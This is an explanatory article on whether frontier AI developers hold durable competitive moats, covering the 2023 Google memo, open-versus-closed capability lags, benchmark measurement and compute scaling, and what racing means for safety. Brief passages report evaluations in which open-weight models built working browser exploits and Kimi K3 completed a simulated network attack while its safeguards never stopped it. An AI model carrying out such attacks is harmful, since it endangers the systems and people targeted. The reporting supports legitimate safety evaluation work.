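# Whether frontier AI developers have a durable competitive moat, and what that means for safety

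## What a moat is and why safety arguments depend on it

In business, a moat is an advantage that lasts because rivals cannot quickly copy or buy it. Since 2023, engineers, investors and safety researchers have argued over whether frontier AI developers have one. Frontier developers are organisations whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached so far, and they include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Investors care because a company without a moat may never earn back what it spends. Safety researchers care because testing a model thoroughly, or holding it back, takes time and money, and how much a developer can spare depends partly on which rivals are behind it and how close they are.

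The image comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who likens a profitable business to a castle under constant attack. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, quotes Buffett's 1999 advice to focus less on how much an industry will change society than on how long one company's advantage in it will last. Buffett made the test stricter in Berkshire Hathaway's shareholder letter for 2007. He wrote that low costs or a worldwide brand could be a moat, but he ruled out industries prone to rapid change because a moat that its owner must keep rebuilding "will eventually be no moat at all". His worst example was airlines, which had grown fast and consumed capital since the Wright brothers while earning investors little or nothing.

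By that standard AI looks unpromising, since it also changes fast and needs a lot of capital. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) rejects the standard, arguing that AI is a race in which a developer can keep charging a premium if it ships its next model before rivals match its last one. The disagreement is partly about what the word "moat" means. If a developer can renew its lead year after year, its moat is not any single model, but it must have some advantage that its rivals lack. That advantage might be its chips, its staff's unpublished methods or its customers' money, and any of these could be a moat in Buffett's sense.

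### Three meanings of the word

People use "moat" to mean three things. A capability lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of another's, measured in months where possible. A barrier to entry is anything that keeps new competitors from reaching the frontier. Pricing power is the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers.

A company can have any one of these without the others. Suppose that in its first year, a developer called Tern has a model six months ahead of every other. Any well-funded team can train one like it, and most customers are satisfied with the quality available a few months earlier, so Tern charges barely more than its costs. In the second year, the price of a competitive training run jumps to $20 billion. Only Tern and three other developers can pay that, so newcomers give up, but the four have equally good models and undercut one another until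 none of them makes money. In the third year, a cheap new method lets dozens of teams reach the frontier, and several overtake Tern. By then, hospitals have built their records software around Tern's model and would need a year to switch, so they pay Tern three times what the model costs to run.

Tern had a capability lead in the first year, a barrier to entry in the second and pricing power in the third. Real arguments often conflate the three. Nicolas, for instance, calls the premium that customers pay for the newest closed models a textbook moat, but accepts that each model keeps its lead for only three or four months. This is evidence of pricing power based on a short capability lead, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer with enough money could join the leaders.

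### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn input text into output text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts each next fragment of an immense collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

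In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Since about the start of 2025, a growing share of progress has come from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question, rather than from model size alone.

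Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For pre-training, it rises roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog that summarised the *International AI Safety Report*. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years for that, and 100,000 such chips running without pause would need about twelve days. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch, including data, staff and computing, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Two developers with equal training compute can still end up with unequal models because one has better know-how. Know-how is unpublished knowledge of data, methods and engineering that raises a developer's compute efficiency, which is the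 capability it gets from a given amount of compute.

Others can get much of the result without doing all of the work. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Nobody can recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of models that stay on their developers' servers. Another shortcut is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It works even when the stronger model's weights are private, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it requires an existing model to learn from, but it can shorten the time that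 followers need to catch up.

### The memo of 2023

The argument over moats in AI began with these shortcuts. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted a document on an internal system, and colleagues shared it thousands of times (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023, *‘We have no secret sauce’*). The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) vouched for its authenticity but said they disagreed with it.

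Sernau was writing in the weeks after Meta's LLaMA models leaked. Meta had released these fairly small models in February to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had put the weights online. Meta had paid for the pre-training but done almost no post-training, which outsiders now supplied. Stanford released Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, on 13 March. A group from several universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, on 30 March. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, gives the scores behind Sernau's argument. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each model relative to ChatGPT, which was set at 100%: LLaMA 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92%, and Google's own chatbot, Bard, 93%.

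Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this sort of work cheap. One weight matrix W in a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a correction to add to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the pair holds 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. Sernau wrote that LoRA can shrink updates by a factor of up to several thousand and that a typical update costs about $100. Successive corrections can also be added together. Each has low rank (at most 8 in this example), but their sum can have a higher rank, so strangers can build on one another's improvements without repeating the pre-training.

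From there, Sernau argued that thousands of people trying ideas on small models, in days and for little money, would improve them faster than a company could improve one giant model that takes months to train. The small models would therefore catch up, and customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Secrecy could not help, because researchers keep moving between companies and take what they know with them. Sernau expected the winner to be whoever owned the platform on which outsiders worked, which then meant Meta, and concluded that Google should publish weights of its own. Sernau was denying all three kinds of moat described above: the lead was closing, entry had become cheap, and pricing power would disappear as a result.

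Most of the replies again distinguished technical moats from business ones. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose work had contributed to the open models, agreed that the big companies' technical moats were eroding but thought their advantages in business and resources would last. Nathan Lambert's *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, published in Interconnects, accepted that models were not a moat but argued that users were, because their habits keep them from switching and their varied requests provide training data that open projects struggle to get. Latent Space recorded at the time that even Emad Mostaque, a long-standing advocate of open models, held that closed models would always outperform them.

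Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, about the memo in a July 2023 interview, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. Hassabis said the memo was real and that he disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. He did not "really think about it as moats". In his account, Google and DeepMind had made most of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and he would bet on them to renew that lead by making the next ones. He also warned that people with bad intentions and little skill could adapt a powerful model once it was freely available, a risk Sernau had barely discussed.

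*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), published the same month as the leak, raised a technical objection. It examined open models trained to imitate closed ones, as Vicuna was. Imitation improved their style and their willingness to follow instructions but did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving, and human raters had trouble seeing these shortcomings. A score of 92% from a judge reading chat transcripts was therefore weak evidence of near-equality (Sernau himself had called the method suspect). The paper concluded that companies could protect an advantage by pre-training strong base models. It follows that when two groups have equally good base models, either can cheaply copy the other's post-training. Distillation has also improved a good deal since 2023, so the finding is a less reliable guide to 2026.

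More than three years on, Sernau's record is mixed. Open models did stay close to closed ones. Nicolas, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Capable models do run on personal machines. In November 2026, Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. People also use open models heavily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, open models have handled more than half of all text since April 2026.

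The forecast about money did worse. Closed models still took 72% of spending on OpenRouter in October 2026, at about six times the price for the same amount of text, even though buyers there are unusually alert to cost. Sernau also misjudged who would build the strong open models. A Letter Day's *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026), which is sympathetic to the open side, names DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Mistral as the leading families. Meta's Llama is not on the list, and all five families were trained by companies with large computing clusters rather than by hobbyists. Those companies took what Sernau had called the hard path. Reaching the frontier remained expensive even after fine-tuning became cheap for everyone.

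Hassabis's bet has also had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and alarmed OpenAI into declaring an internal emergency, yet by August 2026 Google's models trailed the American frontier on tests of intelligence and coding. That month, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google still had its chips, money and search engine, but it had lost the capability lead within a year.

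### Two arguments about safety

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, protect, delay or withhold models under stated conditions. Twelve companies published or updated such commitments in 2025, and most commitments of this kind remain voluntary. To keep one, a developer gives up time, money or performance.

One argument is that a leading developer can be cautious only if its lead is secure. Suppose thorough testing takes three extra months. A developer that is a year ahead can do it and still release nine months before anyone else. A developer that is one month ahead will release two months after a rival that skips the extra testing, and may lose customers, investors and staff to that rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure, noting that a fast pace of development can lead developers to put speed ahead of risk management. On this view,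 a moat is good for safety, and anything that erodes it, such as distillation or leaked research, harms safety as well as shareholders.

Each of the three kinds of moat could help safety in a different way. A capability lead gives a developer time. Pricing power gives it money for safety staff and for computing that earns no revenue. A barrier to entry keeps the number of competitors small, which makes a joint slowdown easier to negotiate and enforce. The argument also assumes that a company with a year's lead would choose to spend some of that time on testing, when it could spend all of it getting further ahead.

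The opposing argument is that a secure leader is answerable to nobody, and that safety resting on one company's lead is fragile. Customers and employees who object to a developer's conduct can leave for a competitor only if there is a good one. Outsiders cannot easily hold the developer to account instead, because they know little about how developers build and test their most advanced systems, and least about internal models, which a developer uses but has not released. Buffett wrote in the Berkshire Hathaway letter that a medical practice built around one brilliant surgeon may earn a great deal, but loses its moat when the surgeon leaves. A careful developer can similarly lose its lead to a rival's discovery or a run of resignations, and a new chief executive can end its caution. Its promises also do not bind the competitors trailing it.

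Sernau made this last point bluntly in the memo. Google and OpenAI restricted how people could use their models, and he called that control "a fiction" because anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. This is an overstatement as long as the free models are weaker. If followers reach each level of capability some months after the leader and publish the weights, the leader's decision to withhold a model gives the rest of the world about that many months to prepare.

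Both arguments can be true of the same company, because a long lead may give it the means to be careful while leaving no one able to force it to be.

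## How far ahead the leaders are, and for how long

Several research groups and two governments have tried to measure how many months ahead the leading developers are, and so how long they could delay without losing their lead. Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. The gaps among closed developers have received less attention, though they probably matter more for racing, since those companies compete for the same customers and staff.

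### Measuring a lag

To measure how far a model lags behind the leaders, researchers put all models on one scale of ability and find when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Building the scale is the hard part, because a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that distinguishes weak models from each other is too easy for strong ones, so researchers have to link many benchmarks together.

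The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability θ and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half of the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

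The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each of more than 50 benchmarks to predict a model's score from its index value. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example of the gap in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

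A follower falls one day further behind every day until it releases a better model, when its lag drops. Lag measured on release day is therefore the follower's smallest. If a developer released a new model every four months, and each was 64 days behind on release, the developer would be about 125 days behind on an average day. Some of the disagreement between published estimates comes only from this difference in when lag is measured.

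### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months behind the leaders since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index. When it repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when no model of any kind was better. Since all the scores are estimates, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model beat that leader in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the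 average lag rose from four months to six.

Governments have looked separately at hacking because the lag there is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where models had to carry out a long attack by themselves, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models because it didn't tune anything to suit them.

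Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar result in October using Epoch's own hacking index and Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. A lag of six or seven months gives defenders little time, and GLM-5.3 was already dangerous. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it took Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

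Estimates of a single model's lag can differ by a factor of four. The table gives the lags of DeepSeek V4 Pro (24 April 2026) and GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) on their release days. The first row uses Artificial Analysis's overall index, as charted in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the last row is calculated from Epoch's published scores and dates.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
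| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | over 7 months | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, best estimates only | at least 8.5 months | 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. The British institute thinks it is for hacking, where it measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But Epoch's average rose slightly, and Raschka's release-day figures show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. The claim that open models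 are rapidly catching up depends heavily on measuring from December 2024, when they were unusually far behind.

The open-closed gap differs somewhat from the gap between China and America, though many people equate them because most of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best American open model on Raschka's figures, Ergo, is about three months behind its Chinese counterpart.

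### Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how quickly impressions of the gap can change, and how much they depend on the comparison. Moonshot launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. On Arena, a site that ranks models largely by users' votes, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for general text, at a 40% lower price.

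Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a gap once estimated at six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Raschka measures lag from the first closed model to reach the same level, and by that measure Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 had about the same lag. Comparing Kimi K3 with Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, gives a lag of only weeks, but this is too short because Opus 4.8 had not set the frontier. It scored 158.3 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 158.6 of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

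A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked it to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

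These preliminary tests covered only one kind of skill, and the institutes did not convert the results into a lag in months. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the model being nearly level with the leaders. They also raise concerns about its safety, because Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts and its safeguards never stopped it from trying.

The excitement was also short-lived. OpenAI and Anthropic had new models on the way, and on 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot fifth among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Anthropic attributes some of Moonshot's progress to distillation of Claude.

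### Why the scores may mislead

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object to putting all models on a single scale. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day and lose interest once developers have mastered them. They count three eras so far: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models, which carry out long tasks with tools. At the start of each, a closed developer makes a discovery and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. The team therefore compared models only within an era, using benchmarks from that time. They found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

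The halving is weak evidence, since three eras give only two halvings and the team chose its benchmarks partly by taste. It also measures the time to match an era's first closed model, and by then the leader usually has a better one. The idea that the gap widens and narrows in cycles is more convincing. The widest gap on the Artificial Analysis index came in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the pattern holds, a small gap in a quiet period is a poor predictor of the gap after the next discovery.

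Old benchmarks hide differences between models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now get near-top scores within months on tests that were supposed to last for years. In CAISI's tests in May, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

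PortBench is also relevant to the suspicion that followers tune their models to public tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which no developer had seen. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the agency's own programming test. CAISI is an American agency judging Chinese products, which may raise doubts about its choice of tests, but it committed to them in advance, and Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model without training for them, but a buyer or regulator would still be misled.

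A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A follower four months behind trails by 2 points at the slower pace and almost 5 at the faster one. At the faster pace, the 8-point gap of early 2026 equals about seven months of progress, which is closer to Epoch's strict estimate than to its headline figure of four months.

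The effect is larger for skills that grow exponentially. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and two models released in April exceeded that trend. A follower that stays 4.7 months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader can. The difference is 30 minutes when the leader can do one-hour tasks, and eight hours after four more doublings, when the leader can do 16-hour tasks.

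All of these figures compare public releases. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had more capable models in reserve, including some they considered too sensitive to release. If a leader releases a model four months after finishing it and a follower does so after only one month, the true lag is three months longer than the public one. Nobody outside the companies can measure these delays. They probably make the lead over open-weight developers look too small, but they could make the gaps among closed developers look either too small or too large, because all of those developers hold models back.

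Six months is a better guess than three or four for the open-weight lag in overall ability in 2026. The lag is between six and eight months by Epoch's strict rule, by its gap in points and by CAISI's private tests. Most of the known biases make the lag look shorter than it is.

### The race among closed developers

The closed developers' lags can be calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates, though no single measurement of them is comparable to those for open models. The table covers major models from the first half of 2026. The fourth column names the first model from another developer to match or beat each model's score.

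| Developer | Model and release date | Score | Rival that got there first | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April | 148.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025, or earlier | at least 8 months |
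| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 7 weeks |

The two shortest lags could easily be zero. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both have confidence intervals of about 158 to 170. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it led Epoch's index by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch later refitted the index with more data, and GPT-5.5 Pro came out ahead. An earlier version of the scores likewise had Gemini 3.1 Pro in the lead when it was released.

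xAI's position is more surprising. Its weights are private and it has enormous resources, yet Grok 4.3 Beta scored lower than the best Chinese open models of the same month. Being closed does not put a company at the frontier. One wouldn't have guessed this from Arena, where the *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings for March: 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so a lead of 22 points means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. That is a fair measure of how similar the chatbots seem to their users, but a poor one of how far apart the developers are on difficult work.

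The order below the top two has also changed quickly. By August Meta and xAI had recovered, though an investor and a Meta employee told Axios that they had not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Google slid to seventh on Artificial Analysis's list in early September, behind two Chinese open-weight developers. It recovered in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That put Google eight points behind, or about seven months of progress at the usual pace, although Fable 5.1 had reached Google's level only ten weeks before.

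Models rarely hold first place for long. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. From Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026, 17 models led the index for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, however small, so some of these changes are noise. It says several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant increases.

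Developers hold the lead longer than individual models do, because the next leading model often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1, which led for 98. On Epoch's scores, Google then led for about three weeks before OpenAI retook first place with o3 and kept it through three more models, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November 2025. OpenAI was ahead for all but about three weeks of those 14 months, while the leading model changed every couple of months. Using Epoch's data, the environmental group Globaia counts 12 times that the record passed from one developer to another between GPT-4 and the score of 174, or roughly once every four months.

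So a lead can last, but only if the developer keeps releasing new models. If the leader in 2026 held its next model back for three months of extra testing, it would probably lose first place to another closed American developer, some months before the best open-weight models caught up.

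## Computing power and capital as barriers to entry

The lead in frontier AI often changes hands, but only among a few companies, and the simplest explanation is that few others can afford to compete. The technology analyst Benedict Evans took this view at a conference in London in May 2025. He saw no network effects in AI and no sign that one winner would take the market, according to *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025). He thought models were becoming commodities and that anyone with enough capital could build one that rivals the best.

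Evans claimed that nobody reaches the frontier without a great deal of money, and that a great deal of money is enough to get there. If both claims are true, capital keeps poorer companies out but gives OpenAI no protection from Google, which is far richer. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

### How much of the frontier is compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests the first claim most directly. It examines how much the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 depended on training compute, release date and developer. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and are adjusted so that random guessing scores zero.

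To estimate training compute, they counted six operations for every parameter and every token (a fragment of text) used in training. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. They then fitted this equation, in which y is a model's score and c is its training compute:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(c) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

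The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The developer effect captures a developer's own know-how, and the remainder captures whatever is specific to one model.

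Any of these effects can be converted into compute by asking how much extra compute would raise the score equally. The answer is a factor of

M = 10^(effect / 0.789).

Models from July 2024 to March 2025 have a period effect of 0.692 compared with models from October 2022 to September 2023. Since 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877 and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute. But the effect for the months in between is 0.702, so there was no measurable shared progress after the middle of 2024. Perhaps progress had moved to reasoning models, which the study excludes.

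The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers. The ranges below follow from the published standard errors, treating 0.789 as exact.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 times | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61 times | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 times | 9 to 57 |
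| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 times | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 times | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 times | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 times | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5 times | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2 times | 0.6 to 8 |

Training compute varies by far more than a factor of 61. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th.

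Compute matters most for frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period they studied, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They estimate that compute explains 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which they summarise as 80 to 90%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone should have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Progress shared across developers added 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

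They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that developers without it will probably fall behind.

### What the study cannot settle

The result does not explain why one of today's leaders is ahead of another. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart and used very different amounts of compute, so compute was bound to explain most of the difference between them. If two developers use the same amount of compute on models released in the same month, compute explains none of the difference between those models.

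The 61 largest models from major developers are more useful for that question. Among them, ten times as much compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds. The gap between OpenAI's effect and Meta's is 0.698, which equals the effect of multiplying compute by 10^(0.698 / 0.467), or about 31. This suggests that know-how matters a good deal among companies that can all afford large models. The evidence is tentative because the sample is small and errors in the compute figures could both shrink the estimated effect of compute and exaggerate the differences between developers.

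Those figures are least reliable for the closed models that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations, a fortieth of that estimate, only in 2025. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute's contribution would drop from 2.9 to 2.1, and more than half of the model's puzzling inefficiency would disappear.

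The team reran the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from that website. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that scored 73.2%, replaces GPT-4.5 as the best late model, and compute still contributes 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. (The paper's table gives the rise as 2.5, which doesn't match the two scores.) The main finding therefore still holds, but the ranking of the leading American companies is no longer reliable. As the table shows, the data are compatible with OpenAI being anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient.

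The high scores for Nvidia and Microsoft also need careful interpretation, because some of their apparent efficiency comes from compute used to train other models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the exam. It needed 10^21.4 operations, a fiftieth of what Google's Flan-UL2 had needed to pass the same mark. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained to match the original's outputs, and the count excludes the compute used to train the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

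The data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models because nobody has recorded how much compute they use while answering. When the team included those models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Post-training and reasoning have become more important since March 2025, so the 80 to 90% figure may be too high for 2026.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Across 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% was not explained by compute, date or developer. Even after controlling for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. A company that can afford only one large training run therefore takes a considerable risk, because it can't discard a failure and try again as a company with more capital can.

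### What the frontier costs now

From 2010 to 2022, the compute used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew 1.4-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson calculate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that spending must therefore have grown 3.6-fold a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues measured costs more directly in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) and found slower growth, of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

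Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed runs and the computers that serve customers. Most of this spending goes into data centers. Evans said the four largest cloud companies had spent more than $200 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and would spend more than $300 billion in 2025. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported that Google planned to raise another $80 billion for its expansion.

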